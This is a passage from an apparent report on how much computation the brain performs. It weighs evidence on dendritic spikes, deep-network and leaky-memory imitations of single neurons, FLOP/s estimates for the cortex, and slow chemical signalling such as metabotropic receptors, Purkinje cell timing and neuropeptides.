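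The tissue came from patients, nearly all of whom were taking drugs for epilepsy. Epilepsy is probably not the cause of the spikes, because the researchers used samples from outside the diseased area and found the same spikes in tissue from the tumour patients. A more serious limitation is that the input came from an electrode rather than from synapses. *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information* (2026) partly addresses this. It simulated synapses that receive spikes at random moments and found the same rise and fall, but only when the model included calcium channels. Larkum, quoted by the research centre ECN Berlin, said that nobody knew how these dendrites operate when the whole brain is active.

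### Do dendrites act independently in living animals?

The strongest evidence for independent dendrites comes from *Dynamics of cortical dendritic membrane potential and spikes in freely behaving rats* (Moore, Ravassard and colleagues, 2017). The researchers implanted bundles of four fine wires in the brains of nine rats. In 25 recordings, the signal changed overnight from the usual faint, distant spikes to much larger, broader ones. The researchers believe that glial cells had grown around the wires and sealed a piece of dendrite against them, so the wires picked up the dendrite's internal voltage without piercing it.

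During sleep, these dendrites produced about 7 spikes a second, more than five times the rate at the cell bodies of pyramidal neurons. While the rats were running, the median rates were 12.8 a second in the dendrites and 2.0 at the cell bodies, a ratio of about six, though the paper's summary gives a tenfold difference. If most dendritic spikes never reach the cell body, a model fitted only to the cell's output leaves out most of the activity inside the cell.

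But Moore and colleagues inferred that they were recording from dendrites from the shape and behavior of the spikes, without seeing the dendrites themselves. The cell bodies in the comparison belonged to other neurons nearby, so the experiment can't show what any one cell body was doing when its own dendrite fired.

Two imaging studies found that activity in dendrites closely matched activity in their own cell bodies. Both used a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, in layer 5 neurons of the visual cortex of awake mice. *Widespread and highly correlated somato-dendritic activity in cortical layer 5 neurons* (Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues, 2019) examined 156 pairs of cell bodies and apical dendrites in five mice. About 97 per cent of the activity, weighted by its size and duration, occurred in the cell body and dendrite together. The correlation between the two signals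 was only 0.54, partly because they rose and fell at different speeds.

Francioni, Padamsey and Rochefort (2019), in *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons*, measured activity further out, in the tuft of fine branches at the top of the cell. Signals in different branches of the same tuft had a correlation of 0.92, and fewer than 3 per cent of events occurred in only one branch. About 40 per cent of the events at the cell body faded before they reached the far end of the tuft. Dendrites were therefore less active than cell bodies, the opposite of what Moore and colleagues reported.

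Differences in method explain some of this disagreement. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues imaged each site about every 65 ms, but a sodium spike lasts only a few milliseconds and may let in too little calcium to show up in the images. Moore and colleagues recorded with wires that could detect these spikes. The studies also differed in animal, brain region and probably cell type.

Dendrites can generate their own spikes and still have activity that is highly correlated with the cell body's. When a calcium spike in a layer 5 cell triggers a burst, the dendrite and the cell body are active together because the dendrite has amplified its input. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues used brain slices to test what their dendritic signals meant. Spikes from the cell body at 50 a second produced no dendritic signal, but spikes at 200 a second did, because they set off a dendritic spike. The researchers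 therefore read their results as evidence that dendritic spikes are a normal part of how these cells work. The high correlations are evidence against the idea that each branch computes separately, but they are compatible with the amplification that Larkum's group described.

Imaging voltage directly avoids some of the problems with calcium imaging. In *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026) recorded voltage simultaneously in the cell body and several dendrites of layer 2/3 neurons in mice, at least 500 times a second. In awake mice, spikes travelling back from the cell body reached the dendrites 77 times a minute, while brief events confined to one branch occurred about three times a minute. None of these local events made the cell body fire. The rate Moore and colleagues found in sleeping rats is equivalent to more than 400 a minute.

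This is the best direct evidence against frequent independent spikes, but it comes from only nine neurons in quietly resting mice. It also suggests that branches can act more independently than they normally do. When the researchers stimulated one branch with light, the response stayed mostly in that branch. They concluded that branches usually behave alike because they receive similar input, not because they have to share a voltage. When a puff of air moved the mouse's whiskers, the dendrites produced plateaus lasting a few hundred milliseconds, which may have been NMDA spikes or the effect of continuing synaptic input.

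The answer also depends on the type of cell. *Simultaneous dendritic voltage and calcium imaging and somatic recording from Purkinje neurons* (Roome and Kuhn, 2018) reports brief voltage hotspots in the fine branches of Purkinje neurons in the cerebellum of awake mice, and calcium spikes that stayed entirely in the dendrites. *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons* (Raus Balind, Lükő and colleagues, 2026) reports that as mice moved through a virtual space, dendrites in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, were mostly active together with the cell body, but less so the farther they were from it.

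### Dendrites and behavior

Dendrites can carry local signals about what an animal is doing even when most of their activity is shared across the cell. Kerlin, Mohar and colleagues (2019), in *Functional clustering of dendritic activity during decision-making*, imaged motor-cortex neurons while mice made decisions based on touch. Most calcium events involved the whole cell, but task-related signals were clustered in stretches of dendrite only about 10 micrometres long. Wong-Campos and colleagues explain how calcium could vary so much within a cell when voltage does not. Calcium spreads about 100,000 times more slowly than voltage, and a small difference in voltage can cause a large difference in how much calcium enters. Since calcium helps to trigger changes in synapses, synapses on different branches could change separately even though the branches contribute to a shared voltage.

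Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, found a clearer difference between dendrites and cell bodies. They trained mice to lick one of two spouts after a sound, then moved the spouts so that the mice had to learn new tongue movements. Activity in the cell bodies of layer 5 neurons in the frontal cortex followed both the cue and the movement. Activity in the tufts mostly followed the cue. After a mistake, tuft activity appeared only when the mouse corrected its movement. The researchers imaged dendrites and cell bodies on alternate days, so they could not compare each tuft with its own cell body. Some of the difference might also arise because weaker activity at the cell body fades before reaching the tuft.

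Experiments that interfere with dendrites provide stronger evidence than those that only observe them. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites* (Francioni et al., *Nature*, 2026) reports an experiment that interferes with them. Researchers normally cannot tell how a particular neuron contributes to a behavior, as MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals* explains, but in this experiment they chose each neuron's contribution themselves. They connected two groups of four or five layer 5 neurons to a display, and mice learned to rotate a striped pattern by changing the activity of these cells.

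The dendrites of these neurons carried signals related to reward and error. The sign of the signal depended on the neuron's role in the task, and it predicted how the neuron's activity would change as the mouse learned. Disrupting the signals with light impaired learning. This suggests that a cortical dendrite can receive a teaching signal, which indicates how its neuron should change and is partly separate from the neuron's output spikes. An integrate-and-fire network that learned this way would have to represent the teaching signal somewhere other than in the neurons' voltages.

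## How much computation do dendrites add?

Estimates of how much computation dendrites add can differ by a factor of more than a million, depending on which published result they use. In one example from Carlsmith, adding ten dendritic subunits to a point neuron increases the arithmetic required by 11 per cent. At the other extreme, a neural network that imitates a single cell with dendrites takes nearly four million times as much arithmetic as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Most of the gap comes from how each model organises its arithmetic.

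### A deep network that imitates one neuron

The largest figure goes back to Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. They simulated a rat's layer 5 pyramidal cell using a compartmental model with dendrites that can produce calcium and NMDA spikes. They sent random spikes to synapses all over the dendrites and recorded the voltage and spikes at the cell body. Then they trained artificial neural networks to predict that output from the input alone, millisecond by millisecond. A cell that is harder to predict requires a larger network.

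They first tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A network with a single hidden unit predicted the neuron's spikes almost perfectly from the past 80 ms of input. The weights it learned decayed exponentially with the age of the input, and the neuron's membrane time constant could be determined from them.

The layer 5 cell was much harder to fit. Ordinary fully connected networks failed, and a good fit required a temporal convolutional network, in which each layer applies a set of filters to the recent output of the layer below. The network had seven layers with 128 filters each. It explained 94.6 per cent of the variation in the cell's voltage and predicted its spikes with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.9911. The AUC is the chance that the network rates a random millisecond with a spike above a random millisecond without one, so guessing would score 0.5 and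 perfect prediction would score 1.

A model with an AUC close to 1 can still make many errors, because spikes are rare. If a neuron fires once a second, 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds are silent, and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces about ten false spikes for every real one.

NMDA receptors caused most of the difficulty in matching the neuron with an artificial network. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the journal version of the work, reports that the network needed five to eight layers for the full cell, but only one hidden layer once the researchers removed these receptors.

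Carlsmith worked out how much arithmetic the seven-layer network needs, and its lead author told him the result looked about right. The cell has 1,278 inputs, and each filter covers 35 ms:

first layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 ms × 128 channels = 5.7 million multiply-adds per ms

other six layers: 6 × 128 channels × 35 ms × 128 channels = 3.4 million multiply-adds per ms

A multiply-add is two operations, so the total of about 9 million multiply-adds per millisecond comes to roughly 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron. A brain with 100 billion such neurons would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. With 86 billion, the figure is 1.6 × 10^21, close to the one Dettmers reached by a different method.

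### Why the network needs so much arithmetic

In the trial on the integrate-and-fire neuron, the network has 8,000 input weights, one for each of 100 synapses at each millisecond of an 80 ms window. Using all of them every millisecond takes 16 million FLOP/s, while updating the neuron itself takes about 5,000 FLOP/s. The method therefore overstates the computation in the simplest neuron by a factor of about 3,000.

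The same reason inflated Dettmers's estimate. A convolutional network keeps no running state, so every millisecond it reprocesses a stored record of its inputs and their timing. It also multiplies by the weights of inactive synapses.

The seven-layer network may do more arithmetic than the simulation it copies. By Izhikevich's count, simulating 1,000 compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley channels would take about 1.2 × 10^9 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of what the network requires, though finer time steps and more types of channel could raise the simulation's total to the network's. Beniaguev and colleagues report that their network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the simulation, but running time also depends on how well a program suits the machine, so the faster run doesn't show that the network does less arithmetic.

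*In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, ELSC, makes the same result sound more modest by saying that it takes 600 to 900 artificial "point neurons" to match one cortical neuron. That is the number of channels in five to seven layers. Most of those units use 4,480 weights each, every millisecond, so they need far more computation than leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, 900 of which would take only 4.5 million FLOP/s to update.

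### The same cell with 5,329 parameters

Beniaguev and colleagues acknowledged that the size of their network was an upper bound and that a much smaller one might exist. They released their data so that others could look for it. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presented a much smaller network.

Their model keeps a small set of numbers, called memory units, each of which fades at its own speed. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026), which builds whole networks of these neurons, writes the update in a form equivalent to

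m_j ← λ_j·m_j + (1 − λ_j)·f_j(s, m), where λ_j = e^(−Δt/τ_j)

Here m_j is one memory unit, τ_j is its time constant, s is the current synaptic input and f is a small neural network with one hidden layer. The first term is a leak, as in the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The second term differs from that neuron's because f can combine inputs nonlinearly and use the current values of all the memory units.

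The basic version reached an AUC of 0.991 with about 53,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 10 million for the convolutional network. Spieler and colleagues then made it smaller by adding branches, so that the model adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite and passes only the totals to f. The smallest version has 45 branches, 65 synapses on each branch and 15 memory units. It reaches an AUC of 0.9915 with 5,329 parameters.

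If every parameter takes part in one multiply-add per millisecond, the computation is as follows.

| Model | Parameters | Spike score (AUC) | FLOP/s per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | about 10 million | 0.991 | 1.8 × 10^10 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | 53,000 | 0.991 | 1.1 × 10^8 |
| Smallest version with branches | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1.1 × 10^7 |

The smallest version needs about 1,700 times less arithmetic than the convolutional network for the same job. A simulation could save more by adding a synapse's weight to its branch only when a spike arrives. Most of the remaining computation is in the small network f, which has 60 inputs, 30 hidden units and 15 outputs. Running f takes 2,250 multiply-adds, and the whole model then needs about 4,700 operations per millisecond, or 4.7 million FLOP/s. Extra synapses would add very little computation, which matters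 because the simulated cell has 1,278 inputs and a real one often has more than 10,000.

Even so, 4.7 million is about 900 times what a plain integrate-and-fire update takes, and some of the extra arithmetic clearly improves the score. On the same data, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron scored only 0.9117. An adaptive one did no better, perhaps because the fitted models rarely reached their threshold and so had little firing to adapt to. A model with one fading memory and no reset, which simply added its inputs, scored 0.9255. It fell short of a perfect score by nearly nine times as much as the smallest branched version did.

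Spieler and colleagues also removed parts of the model to find out which ones it needed. Accuracy fell when they removed the hidden layer, or when they assigned synapses to branches without regard to their location on the cell. The second result is direct evidence that location matters for this cell. But simply adding the inputs within a branch did not reduce accuracy, so the model doesn't need a separate nonlinear calculation for each synapse. The basic version needed between 10 and 20 memory units.

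### Simpler models of dendrites

Carlsmith lists several attempts to summarise dendrites with far less computation. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues compared two networks as stand-ins for a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron. A one-layer network, which amounts to a point neuron, explained 82 per cent of the variance in the model's response. A two-layer network explained 94 per cent, reducing the unexplained variance by two thirds. In the two-layer network, groups of inputs pass through their own nonlinearity before the cell body adds them up.

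In 2018, Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues tested a detailed model of a layer 2/3 cell with input like that in a living animal. Adding up all the inputs and applying a single nonlinearity to the total predicted the voltage at the cell body with more than 90 per cent accuracy. In 2019, Li and colleagues kept the point neuron and added one extra current to represent the interactions between synapses on different parts of the dendrites. The added computation depends on how many interactions the current includes. Twenty active synapses make 190 pairs, so calculating a term for every pair would take many more operations than the five in the neuron's own update.

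The percentages make these results look like stronger evidence than they are. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that the studies by Poirazi's and Ujfalussy's groups did not combine a realistic number of synapses, the full range of dendritic mechanisms and millisecond-precise spike times. Ujfalussy's group predicted only voltage below the firing threshold, not spikes. A model can predict the voltage correctly nearly all the time and still be wrong in the few milliseconds that determine whether the cell fires.

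### The branching-tree argument

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested to Carlsmith a general reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. Most proposals about dendrites amount to nonlinear operations on sums of some of the neuron's inputs. Because dendrites form a branching tree, the number of places where branches combine their inputs can't exceed the number of inputs, which limits the extra arithmetic.

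Carlsmith's example has 1,000 inputs. He allows one operation for each addition and ten for each nonlinearity.

- The point neuron adds 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinearity, which takes 1,010 operations.
- With ten dendritic subunits, each adds 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinearity, for 1,100 operations. The cell body adds the ten results and applies a final nonlinearity, for 20 more. The total is 1,120.

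Each subunit adds only 11 operations, so even a subunit for every input would raise the total by a factor of about 11. The convolutional network exceeds this limit because each of its channels takes input from every channel in the layer below, which no dendritic tree could do.

The argument depends on signals flowing only toward the cell body, but some also travel backwards from it. The amount of computation probably still grows in proportion to the number of pieces, because backward signals use the same connections as forward ones, and a tree of 101 pieces has 100 connections.

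Carlsmith himself points out a more serious weakness in the argument. The argument compares the subunits with a point neuron that performs one operation on every input at every time step. The count-based estimates include an operation for a synapse only when a spike arrives, and most synapses are silent in any given millisecond. A subunit's voltage, however, keeps changing after the spike has passed.

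A neuron with 10,000 synapses that each receive 0.1 to 1 spike a second gets between one and ten spikes per millisecond. A leaky point model of it needs 6 to 15 operations per millisecond, including the neuron's own update. Adding 100 subunits and updating each of them every millisecond, at five operations for the leaky voltage and ten for the nonlinearity, takes another 1,500 operations per millisecond, 100 to 250 times as many as the point neuron needs. Skipping the subunits with no recent input would reduce this somewhat. If a subunit needs updating for 20 ms after each spike it receives, and the spikes arrive at random, between 18 and 87 per cent of the subunits need updating at any moment.

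Even a large multiple can give a modest total when the starting number is small. Those 1,500 operations per millisecond are 1.5 million FLOP/s, and 86 billion such neurons would need 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, just above the top of the range Carlsmith finds plausible. His high-end estimate already allows 100 operations per synaptic event, and compared with that, the total per neuron would rise only 2.5 to 15 times.

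The result depends heavily on the number of subunits. Stephen Baccus, a neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted, recalled an estimate of about five. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) simulated a human layer 2/3 cell that could produce about 25 NMDA spikes at once, independently of one another. Twenty-five subunits would need about 375,000 FLOP/s. Shaul Druckmann, another expert Carlsmith consulted, was sceptical of treating dendrites as small networks of this kind at all.

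### The cell behind the imitation

The deep network and the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron both copy a compartmental model of a rat cell. Neither has been tested against the real cell, because nobody can yet record the inputs at thousands of synapses on a living neuron together with its output. The real cell could be harder or easier to imitate than the compartmental model.

The target may have been too strict. The networks had to match one particular set of spikes to the millisecond, but a real neuron given the same input twice doesn't repeat all its spikes. If the brain can tolerate that variation, a model doesn't have to predict it. On the other hand, the synapses in the simulation received random input spread evenly over the dendrites. Real inputs may arrive in clusters that set off dendritic spikes more often, in which case a simple model might do worse.

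Needing a large network to predict a cell also doesn't mean the cell can do what the network can. Carlsmith compares this to using a supercomputer to predict a hurricane. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, which is to teach a living layer 5 neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that it would work. Success would be strong evidence that simple models leave out a great deal of useful computation.

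The closest test so far used artificial neurons. Spieler and colleagues gave a single Expressive Leaky Memory neuron two spoken digits, encoded as spikes, and trained it to give their sum. It succeeded, while a network of 500 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons never did well. But the neuron needed 100 memory units, several times as many as it took to imitate the layer 5 cell. The researchers warn against drawing direct conclusions about what a biological neuron can learn, in part because brains probably don't use their training method.

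### Most neurons are not large pyramidal cells

Multiplying one cell's computation by 86 billion assumes that every neuron is a large pyramidal cell. Shapira and colleagues estimate that the human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. Most of the brain's other neurons are tiny granule cells in the cerebellum, which have about 15 inputs each, so modeling one doesn't require a network built to handle 1,278 inputs.

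The table treats all 16 billion cortical neurons as pyramidal cells. That is still generous, since some of them are smaller inhibitory cells.

| Model of each cortical neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | 1.8 × 10^10 | 2.9 × 10^20 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron, 53,000 parameters | 1.1 × 10^8 | 1.7 × 10^18 |
| Smallest version with branches | 1.1 × 10^7 | 1.7 × 10^17 |
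| The same, skipping silent synapses | 4.7 × 10^6 | 7.5 × 10^16 |
| 100 subunits updated every ms | 1.5 × 10^6 | 2.4 × 10^16 |
| 25 subunits updated every ms | 3.8 × 10^5 | 6 × 10^15 |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire, with synaptic additions | 6,000 to 15,000 | 1 to 2.4 × 10^14 |

Neurons outside the cortex add little to the upper rows. A granule cell with a cell body and four dendrites, at 15 operations for each piece, needs 75,000 FLOP/s. At that rate, all 70 billion neurons outside the cortex would need about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The cerebellum's Purkinje cells are far larger, with perhaps 100,000 synapses each, but by standard counts there are only about 15 to 30 million of them, well below the 100 million in Dettmers's post. If each one took ten times the computation of the smallest branched model, together they would need at most about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

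The evidence supports some rows better than others. The smallest branched model has matched a detailed simulation's spikes at millisecond precision, so roughly 10^17 FLOP/s is a reasonable figure at that precision. The rows for 25 and 100 subunits are only arithmetic, because nobody has shown that models of exactly that kind reproduce the spikes equally well. These rows may be enough for an estimate based on task performance, which doesn't require exact spike timing.

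### Are human neurons more demanding?

The rat cell could be a poor guide to human neurons, which are bigger. According to the review *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, the dendrites of a human layer 2/3 pyramidal neuron average about 11.6 mm in total length, compared with 5.5 mm in rodents.

Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, tested whether this makes human cells harder to imitate. The work appeared in *PNAS* in 2026 and comes largely from the same group as the seven-layer network. They built compartmental models of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons from all the layers of the cortex that contain such cells. This time they kept the network fixed at three layers and measured how well it predicted each cell. They converted the AUC into a functional complexity index:

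FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives an index of 1. The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22. These averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997, so the network fell short of a perfect score by about twice as much for human cells as for rat cells.

The total surface area of a cell's dendrites alone accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in the index between cells. Synapses also affected the index. Human NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage than rat receptors, and human synapses let through more current. Giving a cell one of these features raised its index slightly, and giving it both raised it a good deal. In a simulated human cell, the response rose sharply when about 35 synapses on one branch were active together, but with rat synapses on the same branch, it did not rise sharply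 even at 50.

Nautilus' *We May Owe Our Intelligence to Our Unique Neurons* quotes a press statement in which Idan Segev, a co-author of the study, called a human neuron "an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device". The index supports a difference between species, and the ranking of the cells stayed almost the same when the researchers used networks with two or seven layers. But the index doesn't count operations, and its value depends on the network used to measure it, so an index 1.7 times as high doesn't mean 1.7 times as much computation.

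In the released data, *FCI neuron TCNs*, the three-layer network scored above 0.992 on every human cell, while the original study needed seven layers to reach 0.991. The human cells therefore look easier to model than the headlines suggested. The three-layer networks don't use less arithmetic, though. Each network's file is 59 megabytes at four bytes per number, so it holds about 15 million weights, more than the seven-layer network had.

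Other comparisons suggest how much a human cell might add in a more efficient model. A human cell has about twice the dendritic length of a rat cell, and Shapira and colleagues give 25 independent NMDA spikes for a human layer 2/3 cell against 14 for a rat's. If computation grows in proportion to the number of branches, either measure would roughly double it. That could be too low, because the 24 cell models have no sodium or calcium channels in their dendrites and so leave out the calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues found in human tissue, which get smaller as the input grows. Aizenbud and colleagues say that accurate models of such channels, checked against experiments, are still rare.

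## What do metabotropic receptors and other slow chemical signals add?

Dendritic spikes and plateaus end within a fraction of a second. Many chemical signals last far longer and change how a neuron responds to its other inputs during that time. Most act through metabotropic receptors, which start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell rather than acting as ion channels themselves. Standard integrate-and-fire models and Kurzweil's estimates leave these reactions out. Imitating the effect of such a signal on a neuron's firing takes very little extra computation, but simulating the reactions themselves could take an enormous amount. The size of the correction therefore depends on how much of the chemistry a simulation can skip.

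### From receptor to response

When a neurotransmitter binds to an ionotropic receptor, the receptor's own pore opens and ions cross the membrane in less than 2 ms, as the philosopher Paul Thagard explains in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002). A metabotropic receptor has no pore. A typical signal takes this route:

1. A neurotransmitter or hormone binds to the outer side of the receptor.
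2. The receptor changes shape and releases a G-protein on the inner side of the membrane.
3. The G-protein switches on an enzyme, which produces many copies of a small messenger molecule, often cyclic AMP.
4. The messenger activates protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins.
5. Some of those proteins are ion channels, which then open more or less readily. Others change which genes are active, and so which proteins the cell makes.

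Each step in a signalling cascade can amplify the signal, since one enzyme may activate hundreds of molecules in the next step. Each step also takes time. According to a textbook Carlsmith cites, metabotropic effects begin slowly and last from hundreds of milliseconds to many minutes. Changes in gene activity take at least minutes. *Understanding molecular signaling cascades in neural disease using multi-resolution models* (Viswan and Bhalla, 2023) describes signalling cascades that last from milliseconds to, potentially, a lifetime.

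The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron in the earlier worked example fires about 36 times a second with a drive of 20 mV and a threshold 15 mV above rest. Suppose a slow chemical signal closes some of its leak channels, raising its membrane resistance by a quarter. The same input current now produces a drive of 25 mV, and the time constant rises from 20 to 25 ms. The interval between spikes becomes 25·ln(25/10), or about 23 ms, so the neuron fires about 44 times a second. A weaker current that used to produce 14 mV of drive, too little to reach the threshold, now produces 17.5 mV and makes the neuron fire about 21 times a second.

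A modeller can imitate this with one slow variable. Let m be the amount of messenger and r the amount produced since the last update:

m ← λ·m + r

θ = θ₀ − k·m

Here λ sets how fast the messenger fades, θ₀ is the usual threshold, and k sets how strongly the messenger changes it. The moving thresholds that predicted spikes so well in the 2009 competition have a similar form, but the neuron's own spikes raised those thresholds, while other cells change this one. A modeller could also let m change the resistance, as in the example, or the strength of the synapses.

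Each update of the variable takes four operations. If the messenger fades over 10 seconds, an update every 100 ms is frequent enough, so the variable adds 40 FLOP/s to the neuron's 5,000. Twenty such variables would add only 800 FLOP/s.

Simulations of whole brains already use this kind of shortcut. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, review a model that represents changes at receptors through a few properties of synapses and cells, without simulating the chemistry inside cells. The model links these changes to activity resembling wakefulness, anaesthesia and deep sleep. They conclude that adding biological detail within each region mainly multiplies the computation by a constant, without changing how it grows with the size of the model. But the model tracks the average activity of populations of neurons, so it can't show whether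 the same shortcut preserves what individual neurons compute. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most brain models still omit neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine regulate whole groups of neurons.

### One circuit, many rhythms

A group of about 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and related animals fires in repeating patterns that control the stomach's muscles. Neuromodulators can change this rhythm without changing the circuit's wiring. Carlsmith quotes the neuroscientist Eve Marder, who has spent much of her career studying this circuit, as concluding that neuromodulators reconfigure circuits, "often massively altering their output".

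Each rhythm on its own is fairly easy to simulate. Marder and her collaborators reproduced the rhythms with Hodgkin-Huxley point neurons. By Izhikevich's count, simulating the whole circuit this way would need about 36 million FLOP/s. The parameters don't have to be exact either. In 2004 work that Carlsmith cites, Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit and found that very different parameter settings could produce similar rhythms.

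In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, suggested that the whole brain might be like this, with different neuromodulators putting a circuit into many possible states and fairly understandable fast computation within each state. He thinks the molecular machinery mainly makes the circuit robust. The activity of particular genes varies a lot from crab to crab, but the levels are correlated within one crab, as if each crab had one of many workable combinations.

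Marder is less satisfied with the simulations. She told Carlsmith that the circuit's mechanisms also let it move smoothly between modes, and that most computational models can't capture those transitions. An integrate-and-fire network fitted to recordings from a single state could therefore do the right amount of arithmetic but still behave incorrectly when the state changes. Fixing this requires knowing which parameters each neuromodulator changes, which depends more on better measurements than on more computing power.

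### A time interval stored inside a cell

In the crab, chemical signals adjust what a network does. Some experiments on the cerebellum suggest that chemistry inside a single neuron can also store a memory that most models store in a network.

The experiments use eyeblink conditioning, a procedure described in *A model for time interval learning in the Purkinje cell*. An experimenter presents a neutral stimulus, such as a tone, and after a fixed delay blows a puff of air at an animal's eye. After many repetitions, the tone alone makes the animal blink, slightly before the puff would have come. The Purkinje cells that control the blink normally fire steadily and inhibit the neurons that would trigger it. *A Purkinje cell Timing Mechanism* reports that during training these cells learn to pause their firing at the right moment, which lets the animal blink.

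Most models place the timing mechanism outside the Purkinje cell. *Flow of Time* describes a version in which the tone sets off activity in a large population of granule cells, and feedback from other neurons makes that activity change from moment to moment. Each moment after the tone therefore has its own pattern of active granule cells, and the Purkinje cell can learn the interval by changing the strength of the right synapses. A network of integrate-and-fire neurons could work the same way.

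In *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (2014), Johansson and colleagues removed the changing pattern by training Purkinje cells in ferrets with electrical stimulation of the parallel fibres, the axons of the granule cells. They replaced the air puff with stimulation of the climbing fibre, which normally signals the puff. Nothing in the first stimulus marked the passing of time, but the cells still learned to pause at the right moment, over intervals of hundreds of milliseconds. *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements* reports that firing was lowest about 75 ms before the second stimulus was due, whichever interval the researchers had used in training.

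After training, the input seems only to start the pause. *A computational passage-of-time model of the cerebellar Purkinje cell in eyeblink conditioning* reports that Johansson's group varied the test stimulus's length from 17.5 to 800 ms and its rate from 100 to 400 pulses a second, and the learned pause did not change. The voltage of a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron fades much too quickly to keep time over hundreds of milliseconds.

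The pause persisted when a drug blocked GABA, the neurotransmitter of the inhibitory neurons that parallel fibres also excite, so those neurons were not producing it. A drug that blocks mGlu7 abolished the pause. This metabotropic glutamate receptor is found at the synapses between parallel fibres and Purkinje cells. *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* takes these results as strong evidence that the Purkinje cell itself measures the interval, stores it and turns it back into a pause.

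The drug results are weaker evidence for the last part of that claim, because blocking a receptor could abolish the pause even if the receptor only starts the timing process. *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses* (Mandwal, Orlandi and colleagues, 2021) describes mGlu7 as initiating the response and proposes a set of reactions that could do the timing. Nobody has yet identified the molecules and currents involved.

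The artificial stimulation also shows only what a Purkinje cell can do. In an intact animal, granule cells may supply a changing pattern as well. The review *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time* lists experiments and models that support each mechanism, and the cerebellum may use both.

If the timer is real, simulating it would take little computation. A single timer per cell that takes three operations every millisecond would need 3,000 FLOP/s, which is less than the neuron's ordinary update. If every synapse had its own timer, a Purkinje cell with 100,000 synapses would need 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s, and 30 million such cells would need 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, several times as much as a whole brain of simple integrate-and-fire neurons. But the simulation would have to update only the timers that were running, and it could avoid even those updates by calculating when each pause would end as soon as the pause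 began.

The experiment is clearer evidence against the assumption that all learning consists of changes in synaptic strength. A simulation built only from a perfect map of synaptic strengths would lack whatever a Purkinje cell stores in another form.

### Signals outside the wiring diagram

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and nearly all the connections between them are known, so researchers can use it to test how much a wiring diagram leaves out. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time with light and recorded how others responded. The signals differed from what the wiring diagram predicted, partly because neurons also release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can reach cells with no synapse in between. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues,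 2023) maps which neurons could signal to which others in this way and describes a dense network in addition to the one formed by synapses.

Mammals have such networks too. Carlsmith cites evidence from gene activity for dozens of neuropeptide networks that link the neurons of the cortex. A count-based estimate leaves out these links because it counts only synapses.

Counting links overstates the omission. Neuropeptides can spread for hundreds of micrometres and last for minutes, so one release reaches many cells. Leng and Ludwig, whom Carlsmith quotes, call neuropeptides "public announcements". Releases are also rare. A nerve terminal may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of neuropeptide, and cells that produce the hormone oxytocin release about one packet every few seconds. If every neuron in the brain released one packet every three seconds, the total would be about 3 × 10^10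 releases a second, at least 300 times fewer than the number of synaptic events.

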